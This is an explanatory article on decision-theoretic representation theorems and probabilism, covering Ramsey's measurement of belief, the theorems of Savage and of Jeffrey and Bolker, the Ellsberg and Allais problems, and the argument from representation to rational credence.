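# Representation theorems and probabilism: from Ramsey and Savage to AI coherence arguments

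## Degrees of belief, preferences and Ramsey's method of measuring both

In decision theory, a representation theorem is a proof that a numerical formula can reproduce an agent's preferences if they obey certain axioms. The formula is usually expected utility, which means that the agent ranks its options as if it had given every possible outcome a utility and a probability, then compared the options' average utilities, weighted by probability. Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched such a theorem in 1926 to measure how strongly people believe things. The statistician Leonard Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey later worked out their own. Many philosophers use such theorems to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

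### Credences and the laws of probability

A person can be nearly sure that a train will arrive on time and think rain tomorrow about as likely as not. Philosophers write such a degree of belief in a proposition as a number from 0 to 1 and call it a credence, with 1 for certainty that the proposition is true and 0 for certainty that it is false. The laws of probability place three conditions on these numbers:

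- No proposition has a probability below 0.
- A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it will not", has probability 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Probabilism is the thesis that beliefs come in degrees and that rational degrees of belief, or credences, obey the laws of probability. Someone with credence 0.4 in rain and 0.5 in no rain breaks these laws, since the two numbers should add up to 1. It is not obvious what mistake this person has made, or even what the numbers represent. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, compares them with numbers for weight. Weights are not themselves numbers, but numbers can represent them because relations among the numbers mirror relations among the weights. For belief, one can look for the matching relations within the system of beliefs,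 for instance in which propositions a person finds more likely than others. Ramsey looked instead at how beliefs combine with desires to produce preferences.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

An agent strictly prefers one option to another if it finds the first more desirable, and is indifferent if it finds them equally desirable. Almost every theory of preference includes two axioms, completeness and transitivity. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it also finds C at least as good as A. Both axioms have critics. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, where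 it is doubtful that a rational agent must rank the two outcomes at all.

If there are finitely many options and the preferences are complete and transitive, we can give each option a number, its utility, so that preferred options get higher numbers. These utilities are ordinal, meaning they represent only the order of the options, so their averages are useless. For example, an even chance of options with utilities 2 and 4 has an average utility of 3, while an even chance of options with utilities 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5. But if 5 is the highest utility, we can raise it to 10 without changing the order, and the second average becomes 5, which is higher than the first.

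Averaging needs an interval scale, on which the distances between numbers also carry information. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the usual example. The zero point and the size of a degree are conventions, but whether two differences in temperature are equal does not depend on them. Because the zero point is a convention, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Similarly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, a utility of 2 does not mean twice as much value as a utility of 1.

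Preferences between gambles provide the missing distances between utilities. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Any two utility scales for the same preferences are related by a positive linear transformation, which means that you can get one from the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

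The value of the traveller's lottery is its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. Here that is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The example assumes that the traveller values lotteries this way. A representation theorem replaces that assumption with axioms about preference. In general, the theorem is that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, then there are a probability function and a utility function such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. A second part, on uniqueness, specifies which other probability and utility functions would represent the same preferences.

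Some of the axioms follow from the existence of the representation. Transitivity is one, because numbers are transitively ordered and the preferences must match their order. The proof also needs structural axioms, usually to ensure a rich enough set of options, but nobody defends these as demands of rationality.

### Why Ramsey measured belief by action

Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* (1931) in 1926, and it was published after his death. It begins by criticizing the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that probability is an objective logical relation between propositions and that people can perceive it. Ramsey replied that he did not perceive it, and suspected that others did not either, because they agreed so little about it. He proposed instead that the laws of probability are a logic of partial belief, so he had to say what a degree of belief is.

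Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. The belief need not ever lead to action, just as arsenic is a poison even if nobody eats it. A belief that the earth is round, for example, would guide a person's actions wherever it was relevant. Ramsey thought it plainly false that the degree of a belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He also saw no reason why a scale of feelings, with just perceptible differences as its units, should bear any simple relation to a scale of probabilities.

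Ramsey's first illustration is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right, takes it, and then sees someone across the fields who could give directions. The more confident the traveller is, the shorter the detour worth making to ask. If r is the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f the disutility of the longest detour worth making, then the traveller's credence that the road is right is 1 − f/(r − w). For example, if r − w is 10 and f is 2, the credence is 0.8.

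The formula works only if the destinations and the detour already have numerical values. Sums of money could serve as these values, and the old way to measure a belief was to find the lowest odds at which a person would bet on it. Ramsey called this method "fundamentally sound" but inexact. An extra pound matters less to someone who has many, people like or dislike the excitement of betting, and the offer of a bet may itself change the person's opinion. Tiny stakes reduce the first problem, but people are reluctant to bother with them.

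A choice depends on both belief and desire, and the observer knows neither. To separate them, Ramsey assumed a psychological theory: people act in the way they think most likely to bring about what they want, and weigh each good or bad outcome by their credence that it will come about. He granted that psychologists had discarded the theory, but compared it with Newtonian mechanics, which is false and still useful. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, defends the theory as a starting point for measurement, since nobody measures anything without some theory of it. It is weaker as a defence of probabilism, because Ramsey never argued for the expected-utility rule from which his laws of belief follow. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of probability with one that treats it as a consistency condition on the theory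 that people act to maximize expected utility.

### From swapped stakes to a scale of value

In Ramsey's method, an agent ranks outcomes, which Ramsey called possible worlds, and gambles of the form "α if p is true, β if p is false", where α and β are outcomes. To obtain the ranking, Ramsey imagined an experimenter with the power of the Almighty who offers the agent choices among these options. Jeffrey objected that coming to believe in such an experimenter would substantially change the agent's beliefs, which the method is meant to measure. Bradley answers that the agent need not believe that the gambles are on offer, but only judge which she would prefer if they were. The method then depends on introspection about preferences, but not on introspection about degrees of belief, which was the kind Ramsey distrusted.

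A gamble's condition may also matter to the agent in its own right. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, imagines a choice between a puppy and a kitten where the condition p is that puppies spread disease and kittens do not. The truth of p changes what the puppy is worth, so preferences over such gambles mix the value of the prizes with the value of p. Ramsey therefore began with what he called ethically neutral propositions, whose truth or falsity the agent does not care about, whatever else is the case. The proposition that a tossed coin lands heads looks like a good candidate.

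Let p be ethically neutral, and let the agent prefer α to β. Offer a choice between "α if p, β if not" and the same gamble with the stakes swapped, "β if p, α if not". An agent that thought p more likely than not would want the better prize on p; one that thought it less likely would want it on not-p. Indifference therefore fixes the credence at 1/2. In symbols, with c for the credence in p and the Greek letters now standing for utilities,

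αc + β(1 − c) = βc + α(1 − c),

and since α and β are unequal, c must equal 1 − c.

Ramsey used a proposition p of credence 1/2 to define equal differences of value. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not". Every outcome has a weight of one half, so the weights cancel and α + δ = β + γ, which gives α − β = γ − δ. An observer can therefore identify equal differences of value from the agent's preferences and use them to construct a scale of value.

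Suppose we assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. An outcome is halfway between them, and gets 0.5, if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and the gamble "best if heads, worst if tails". An outcome gets 0.25 if the agent values it equally with the gamble "the halfway outcome if heads, worst if tails". Repeated halving makes the scale as fine as we like.

Once the scale exists, p need no longer be ethically neutral or have credence 1/2. If the agent is indifferent between α for certain and "β if p, γ if not", its credence in p is

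(α − γ) / (β − γ).

This is the expected-utility equation α = cβ + (1 − c)γ, solved for c. An agent who is indifferent between the quarter point for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome if it rains and the worst if it is dry has credence (0.25 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.25 in rain. The choice of scale makes no difference. If the worst outcome is at 10 and the best at 50, the quarter point is at 20, and (20 − 10)/(50 − 10) is again 0.25. Ramsey added that β must include the truth of p and γ its falsity, so the best outcome here must include rain and the worst must include dry weather. He also had to assume that the ratio is the same for all stakes. If the prize for rain is the halfway outcome instead of the best one, the agent should be indifferent between the gamble and a certain outcome at 0.125, since 0.125/0.5 is also 0.25. An agent who is indifferent at some other point has no single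 credence in rain for the method to measure.

### Ramsey's axioms and the laws of belief

Ramsey listed eight axioms under which the scale of value exists. In words:

1. There is an ethically neutral proposition in which the agent has credence 1/2.
2. Any two such propositions are interchangeable as conditions of a gamble. Ramsey attached to this the rule that if α − β equals γ − δ, the agent prefers α to β exactly when it prefers γ to δ.
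3. Indifference between options is transitive.
4. Equality of differences in value is transitive.
5. For any three values there is exactly one fourth that completes an equation of differences.
6. For any two values there is exactly one value halfway between them.
7. An axiom of continuity: any progression has a limit.
8. An axiom of Archimedes, whose usual effect is that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

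The first, fifth and sixth axioms are structural. Unless the agent is indifferent to everything, the sixth by itself requires infinitely many outcomes, because it implies that there is another value between any two unequal values.

From the axioms and definitions Ramsey derived four laws for credences, which lie between 0 and 1. For two of them he needed credence in p given q, which is roughly the credence that shows in a bet on p that counts only if q is true. He measured it with gambles that have three possible outcomes: one if p and q are both true, another if q is true and p false, and a third if q is false. It is not the credence that the agent would have in p after learning q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) illustrates this with a card drawn from a pile that holds two red kings and one black. Credence in red given a king is 2/3, but someone who draws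 a king and looks at it will be certain of its colour. The laws are:

- Credence in p plus credence in not-p equals 1.
- Credence in p given q plus credence in not-p given q equals 1.
- Credence in "p and q" equals credence in p times credence in q given p.
- Credence in "p and q" plus credence in "p and not-q" equals credence in p.

The first law follows from the definition. "β if p, γ if not" is the same gamble as "γ if not-p, β if p", so the credence in not-p is (β − α)/(β − γ), and this added to (α − γ)/(β − γ) gives 1. The last law yields the addition rule for propositions that cannot both be true. If p and q are two such propositions, "p or q" divides into the case where p is true, which amounts to p, and the case where p is false, which amounts to q, so the credences in p and q must add up to the credence in "p or q". Ramsey concluded that anyone whose credences broke these laws would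 choose differently depending on how the options were worded, and could have a book made against him.

### What Ramsey left unproved

Ramsey asserted that the eight axioms allow values to correspond one to one with real numbers, but he gave no proof. He thought that working out the mathematical logic in detail would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two. He also did not spell out the seventh and eighth axioms.

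Bradley fills the gap with the theory of measurement that descends from the German mathematician Otto Hölder. Suppose that one can rank all differences between pairs of objects completely and transitively, that reversing two differences reverses their order, that adjacent differences add up, that there are always objects to match a given smaller difference, and that an Archimedean condition holds. Then one can assign numbers to the objects so that larger differences between objects correspond to larger differences between numbers, and the assignment is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Bradley's proof shows that preferences over gambles on a half-credence proposition generate such a ranking. It requires adding completeness, which is missing from Ramsey's list, as an explicit assumption, while Ramsey's fourth axiom supplies the transitivity of differences. Bradley sees no other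 justification for that axiom, and so treats the list as conditions that make measurement possible, rather than as principles that a rational person would accept before accepting expected utility.

The derivation of the laws of belief had a gap too. Ramsey assumed that for every value there is a world with that value in which p is true and another in which p is false. Bradley finds this inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework and replaces it with the assumption that, for any two propositions P and Q, there is some R such that the agent values P and R together exactly as much as Q. In other words, however good or bad something is on average, some imaginable circumstances would make it as good or bad as anything else.

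### The dispute over ethical neutrality

The whole construction depends on the first axiom, but Ramsey gave no reason to believe that even one ethically neutral proposition exists. His definition borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's logical atomism, which holds that every proposition is built out of atomic ones that can be true or false independently of one another. An atomic proposition is neutral if two worlds that differ only in its truth always have equal value. The philosopher J. H. Sobel objected that almost no proposition meets this definition. Even the proposition that the American politician Dan Quayle has an even number of hairs fails, because in some worlds one has bet money on it. Elliott thinks this objection fails, since worlds that differ in only one atomic proposition do not differ in who gets paid. The problem with the definition is that few philosophers now accept atomism,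 and without it the idea of two worlds that differ in a single proposition no longer makes sense.

Bradley defines ethical neutrality without using atomic propositions. P is ethically neutral if, for every proposition Q, the agent is indifferent between Q, Q with P, and Q with not-P. Perhaps no proposition fits this definition exactly, but some come close, and Bradley thinks that is enough for such an idealized theory. Bradley also thinks that assuming there are such propositions is less demanding than Savage's assumption that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world.

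Elliott gives a counterexample that applies even if propositions need only be close to neutral. Let P be the proposition that a coin lands heads, and let Q be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it does not and I get kicked in the shins". Given Q, I receive the money if P is true and the kick if P is false. One can construct such a Q for any proposition that is neither necessary nor impossible, so no such proposition is close to neutral in Bradley's sense. The definition avoids the counterexample if Q ranges only over the highly specific outcomes that serve as prizes, because this disjunction is not one of them. But then whether any neutral proposition exists depends on exactly what the outcomes are, which Ramsey left vague.

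Elliott's remedy is to drop the neutrality requirement. Ramsey needed it because he put the same two outcomes into both gambles, so each outcome had to be compatible with both p and not-p. Elliott instead uses different outcomes of equal value. Two have value x, one including the truth of p and the other its falsity, and two have value y, again one of each kind. If x and y differ and the agent is indifferent between "x if p, y if not" and "y if p, x if not", the agent's credence in p is 1/2 by the same algebra as before. Each outcome already settles whether p is true, so the agent can care about p to any degree without distorting the comparison.

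Elliott uses nine axioms that follow this pattern to prove that a utility scale exists, and further conditions then yield credences. The approach requires a new structural axiom, which Elliott grants is reasonably strong. It says that for every pair of outcomes there is some half-credence proposition, an outcome equal in value to the first in which that proposition is true, and an outcome equal in value to the second in which it is false.

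## The theorems of Savage and of Jeffrey and Bolker

Ramsey needed a proposition of credence 1/2 before he could measure anything else. If the agent already knows the probabilities, as at a fair roulette table, we only have to derive its utilities from its preferences. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem for this case in 1944. In 1954, Savage used their theorem as the last step in deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

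### Lotteries with known probabilities

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the options are lotteries over a finite set of prizes, and any mixture of two lotteries is also a lottery. There are four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, and the others are:

- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, this does not change when each is mixed with the same third option C in the same proportion.

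Preferences obey the four axioms exactly when some utility function on the prizes represents them as maximizing expected utility. That function is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

Critics object to continuity because many people think that no chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

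People make most choices without being given the probabilities of the outcomes. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit may have weather records, but she still has to judge how well they apply to that day.

### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage separated what an agent is uncertain about from what it cares about. States are the ways the world might be that the agent cannot control, and an event is a set of states. Outcomes are what the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

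The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who has credence 0.6 in rain. With an umbrella she stays dry but encumbered in either state, which has utility 5. Without one she gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and is dry and free if it does not (utility 10). The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

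Savage started from preferences between acts, without the numbers, and imposed six axioms, along with an assumption about which acts there are.

| Axiom | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Domain assumption | The agent's preferences cover every possible assignment of outcomes to states. | Structural |
| Ordering | Preferences are complete and transitive. | Transitivity: rationality. Completeness: disputed |
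| Sure-thing principle | A comparison of two acts ignores the states in which they have the same outcome. | Rationality |
| State neutrality | The agent ranks outcomes in the same order given any event that it does not rule out. | Disputed |
| Probability principle | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | Rationality, linking belief and preference |
| Non-triviality | The agent is not indifferent between all acts. | Structural |
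| Non-atomicity | If the agent prefers one act to another, the states divide into finitely many events so small that putting any given outcome, however good or bad, on one of them in either act leaves the preference as it was. | Structural |

Acts with infinitely many outcomes require one more axiom. The philosopher Patrick Suppes counted only non-triviality and non-atomicity as structural, while the philosopher James Joyce added the domain assumption and completeness. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, agrees with Joyce because the domain assumption requires the extra acts to exist and completeness requires the agent to have judgements about them. Bradley also doubts that rationality demands state neutrality, and treats it as a rule for describing outcomes in enough detail.

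### From bets to probabilities to utilities

The first stage of Savage's proof derives an agent's beliefs from its preferences between bets. Suppose an agent prefers winning a prize if E happens to winning the same prize if F happens. Savage defined this as finding E more probable than F. The probability principle ensures that the agent would have the same preference if the prize were different.

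The sure-thing principle makes this relation behave like probability. Let G be an event that cannot happen together with E or with F. A bet on E and a bet on F both pay nothing if G happens. If we change both bets so that they also pay the prize if G happens, they still have the same outcome in that case, so the agent's preference between them must stay the same. So E is more probable than F exactly when "E or G" is more probable than "F or G", which is the comparative version of the addition rule.

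Non-atomicity lets us derive numerical probabilities from the agent's ordering of events by probability. It guarantees that there are events as improbable as we like, such as a particular long sequence of coin tosses. Ten tosses of a coin that the agent thinks fair have 1,024 equally probable sequences. If the agent finds rain more probable than a set of 300 of these sequences and less probable than a set of 301, the agent's probability of rain lies between 300/1,024 and 301/1,024, or about 0.293 and 0.294. More tosses narrow the interval, and only one probability function fits all such comparisons.

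In the second stage, each act becomes a lottery that gives each outcome the probability of the event in which the act produces it. Savage showed that preferences between these lotteries obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem supplies the utilities. The result is a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

The probability function is unique only if we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. State neutrality does not guarantee this, because it concerns only the order of the outcomes. Bradley shows that one can always give the states equal probabilities and adjust the utilities to compensate. In the walker's case, we can change the probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.5, multiply all utilities in rain by 1.2 and multiply those in dry weather by 0.8. Taking the umbrella is still worth 0.5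 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 and leaving it 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Her preferences between acts therefore do not determine whether her credence in rain is 0.6 or 0.5.

### Ellsberg's urn and Allais's tickets

People often choose in ways that break Savage's axioms, and some stand by their choices when told this. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not wish to conform to the axioms. In the best-known one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red to one that pays $100 if it is black. Most also prefer a $100 bet on black or yellow to a $100 bet on red or yellow.

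No probability function fits both choices. If people bet on what they find more probable, the first choice implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, the probability of red. The second implies that the probability of yellow is also below 1/3, because 2/3, the probability of "black or yellow", must be greater than 1/3 plus the probability of yellow. But the probabilities of black and yellow must add up to 2/3. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow.

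People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains* (2003) accommodates this by deriving probabilities only for a limited class of events. For the urn, that could mean assigning a probability to red but not to black. Most of Savage's supporters call the common choices irrational, while others conclude that rational credences need not obey the laws of probability. Bradley instead holds that the choices are both rational and consistent with Savage's axioms.

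The French economist Maurice Allais devised a different problem in the early 1950s. In Bradley's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–10 | Tickets 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. The last column is the same within each pair, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice, and without it A is identical to C and B to D. If $0 has utility 0, someone who maximizes expected utility prefers A to B only if 0.10 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.09 × u($5 million), and prefers D to C only if it is less.

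Allais's choices violate expected utility theory but can be consistent with credences that obey the laws of probability. Someone who makes these choices can believe that every ticket has a 1/100 chance, and dislike a small risk of ending up with nothing when they could have had a million for certain. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, derive such credences from preferences that need not maximize expected utility. So a defender of probabilism does not need the full-strength sure-thing principle. Ellsberg's choices are the greater threat because, as Kopylov notes, Machina and Schmeidler's derivation does not cover them either.

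Another defence of the sure-thing principle describes Allais's outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, so it is worse than winning nothing after choosing D. The two choices then no longer differ only in the last column, and the conflict disappears. This defence makes the principle hard to test, since an observer cannot see regret in the table. It also adds to the problems with Savage's domain assumption.

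### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's agent must have preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. If "a miserable wet stroll" is an outcome, one of the acts produces a miserable wet stroll in every state, including those in which it does not rain. Savage needed such constant acts to compare outcomes.

Making the outcomes vaguer would not help, because state neutrality requires each outcome to have the same value in every state. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than "I drink lemonade". But the domain assumption then requires an act that has this outcome even when the weather is cold.

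The mathematician Robert Aumann raised this objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that an outcome is ultimately an experience, whose value need not depend on what caused it, and that impossible acts serve as "something like construction lines in geometry". Bradley finds neither reply convincing. Most people prefer amusement to sadness, but not when a close friend has just died, so even the value of an experience can depend on the state. With life insurance, the relevant outcome is that the policy pays out and the holder is dead, and it is hard to see why rationality would require a preference about getting that outcome in a state where the holder is alive.

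Savage's states raise a further difficulty, because the sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. Suppose a smoker takes "I live long" and "I die early" as the states. She enjoys smoking in either case, so comparing the acts state by state favours smoking, although smoking makes an early death more likely. The states could instead describe how her body tends to react to smoke. But to choose such states, an observer must already know which states she thinks are independent of her acts, even though the method was supposed to discover her beliefs.

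Even where the method works, it measures credences only in events. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that it assigns no credence to the proposition that I will eat dinner tomorrow, if that depends partly on what I do.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Jeffrey's theory, published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), has only one kind of object. Propositions are what the agent believes to some degree and also what it desires to some degree, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are incompatible propositions that together cover all the ways for p to be true, then

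Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p),

where P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given p.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, considers a swim during which I may get cramp. If a swim with cramp has desirability −5, one without has desirability 10, and the probability of cramp given a swim is 0.1, then the swim has desirability 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. A swim with cramp divides in turn into cases where I drown and cases where I do not. Such divisions can go on forever, so the theory does not need outcomes whose value is independent of belief.

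The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem in the 1960s. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and there is a structural axiom that every possible proposition divides into more specific ones. Two further axioms do most of the work:

- Averaging: if p and q are incompatible and the agent prefers p to q, then "p or q" lies strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, then "p or q" is exactly as good as each.
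- Impartiality: let p and q be incompatible and equally good, and let r be incompatible with both and better or worse than they are. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then the same holds for every other proposition that could take the place of r.

Impartiality is a test of equal probability. Suppose p and q have desirability 0, and r has desirability 1 and probability 0.2. If p also has probability 0.2, then "p or r" has desirability 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If q has probability 0.3, then "q or r" has desirability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. These desirabilities are equal only if p and q are equally probable, and the axiom ensures that the choice of r does not affect the result. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome complains that one has to assume expected utility to see why the axiom is reasonable, but adds that the same is true of Savage's probability principle.

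In Jeffrey's theory, the agent no longer needs preferences about impossible acts, because the ranking excludes propositions the agent is certain are false. The theory also allows smoking to affect how long the smoker lives, since its formula uses the probability of a long life given that she smokes. It does not assume the sure-thing principle, and its Averaging axiom is much weaker. Jeffrey also avoids gambles that would change how the world works, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

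But a probability given an act reflects what the act is evidence for, as well as what it causes. Broome illustrates this with twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. If each is 90% sure that the other will do the same as she does, Jeffrey's formula gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 for being nice and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 for being nasty. Yet each twin does better by being nasty, whatever the other does. Broome concludes that the formula correctly measures how good the news of an act would be, but may be wrong as a guide to what to do.

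### One set of preferences, two probability functions

Preferences determine probabilities and utilities less precisely in Bolker's theorem than in Savage's. Suppose that all desirabilities lie between −1 and 1 and that the tautology, the proposition that is true whatever happens, has desirability 0. Let X and not-X each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 0.5 and −0.5. We can then multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + Des/2, where Des is the proposition's desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number.

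| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| not-X | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.667 |

The new numbers obey the laws of probability. Each new probability is the old one plus half the product of the old probability and desirability, and both terms add up across incompatible propositions. The preferences are also unchanged, since the propositions keep the same order of desirability. Yet X is as probable as not-X on one representation and considerably more probable on the other, so the agent's preferences do not even settle which propositions it finds more likely.

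The probabilities are fixed only if desirabilities have no upper and no lower limit. In that case any such transformation would make some probabilities negative. Broome sees no intuitive way to describe the preferences that make desirabilities unbounded in both directions. Having no best and no worst proposition is not enough.

Joyce does not regard the looseness as a defect, because he thinks we should not expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine a person's beliefs. If we want a unique probability function, we can add axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely than others. But we then derive the function partly from the agent's beliefs, rather than from preferences alone.

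Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, still relies only on preferences but extends them to conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip is off". Preferences over these prospects can distinguish between the two representations of X. One such prospect leads to a version of X with desirability 0.8 if X is true, and to a version of not-X with desirability −0.8 if X is false. With the original numbers, its value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 0, the same as the tautology. The transformation turns 0.8 into 0.571 and −0.8 into −1.333, so the value becomes 0.625 × 0.571 + 0.375 × (−1.333), or about −0.14. An agent that is indifferent between this prospect and the tautology therefore fits only the original numbers.

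Conditional prospects resemble Savage's acts, but the value of what happens may depend on the condition, so Bradley need not assume state neutrality. He still needs strong structural assumptions, including the one he used to repair Ramsey's derivation of the laws of belief.

### Incomplete preferences and sets of probabilities

All these theorems assume completeness, which means that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Few people have such complete preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements we make without requiring us to make them. Jeffrey proposed a weaker requirement, that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the missing preferences can be filled in without breaking any of the axioms that rationality does impose.

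The same idea can defend other structural axioms. Someone who has never thought about a thousand tosses of a coin is not irrational, and she could add preferences about them without giving up any she already has. The defence works less well for Savage's domain assumption, because a full extension would have to include preferences about wet strolls in dry weather, whereas in Jeffrey's framework the agent only has to consider more propositions.

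Extendibility also weakens the conclusion. Suppose an agent prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to a 30% chance of $100, and prefers a 40% chance of $100 to the bet, but has no preference between the bet and any chance in between. One way of completing these preferences gives rain a probability of 0.31, and another gives it 0.39. The agent's preferences then correspond to a set of probability functions, none of which is a better candidate than the others for the agent's credences.

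Having no preference here is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between the bet on rain and a 35% chance of $100, it would prefer the bet once the prize for rain was raised to $101. The agent instead has a preferential gap, which means that slightly improving one option need not make the agent prefer it.

Sets of probabilities also allow another interpretation of the common choices in Ellsberg's urn. If those choices express preferences, no extension can make the preferences obey Savage's axioms, because no probability function fits them. But someone who knows nothing about the proportion of black balls might have a set of probability functions that together give black every probability from 0 to 2/3, and no preference between betting on red and betting on black. She then needs another rule for choosing. If she picks the bet with the higher minimum expected payoff,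 she will make the common choices. She will take red over black, because red is worth $33 on every function and black may be worth nothing. She will also take "black or yellow", worth $67 on every function, over "red or yellow", which may be worth only $33.

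## From being representable to being rational: the argument for probabilism and the Dutch-book argument

The theorems of Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey concern how we can represent a person's preferences, while probabilism concerns what a person's credences should be like. An argument from the theorems to probabilism therefore needs further premises. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, sets it out as follows:

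- The Rationality Condition: the axioms are demands of rational preference.
- The theorem: if a person's preferences obey the axioms, we can represent the person as having credences that obey the laws of probability.
- The Reality Condition: if we can represent a person as having such credences, the person really has them.
- The conclusion: a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability.

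Ellsberg's urn and the doubts about completeness threaten the Rationality Condition. Someone who accepts every axiom can still reject the Reality Condition. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities but keeps all his old preferences. Because his preferences are unchanged, the theorem assigns him the same probabilities as before, which no longer match his credences.

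### Leonard and Maurice

Zynda tests the Reality Condition with two characters who have exactly the same preferences. Leonard's credences obey the laws of probability, and he maximizes expected utility. Maurice's degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. Where Leonard has credence p, Maurice has the degree of belief

b = 9p + 1.

Before the roll of a fair die, Leonard has credence 1/6 in each face and 1/2 in an even number. Maurice has a degree of belief of 2.5 in each face and 5.5 in an even number. His degrees of belief in two, four and six add up to 7.5 rather than 5.5, so they break the addition rule.

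Maurice also combines belief with utility in a different way. If he just multiplied utilities by degrees of belief, a prize of utility 10 for an even number would be worth 55 when he thought of "even" as one case and 75 when he thought of it as three. He avoids this by first subtracting 1 from each degree of belief. The value of an act f is then

V(f) = Σ (b(s) − 1) · u(f(s)).

Since b − 1 is 9p, every option is worth nine times as much on Maurice's rule as on Leonard's, so the two men rank all options alike. The gamble that pays a prize on an even number is worth 5 to Leonard and 45 to Maurice. A certain outcome of utility 4 is worth 4 to Leonard and 36 to Maurice, so both prefer the gamble.

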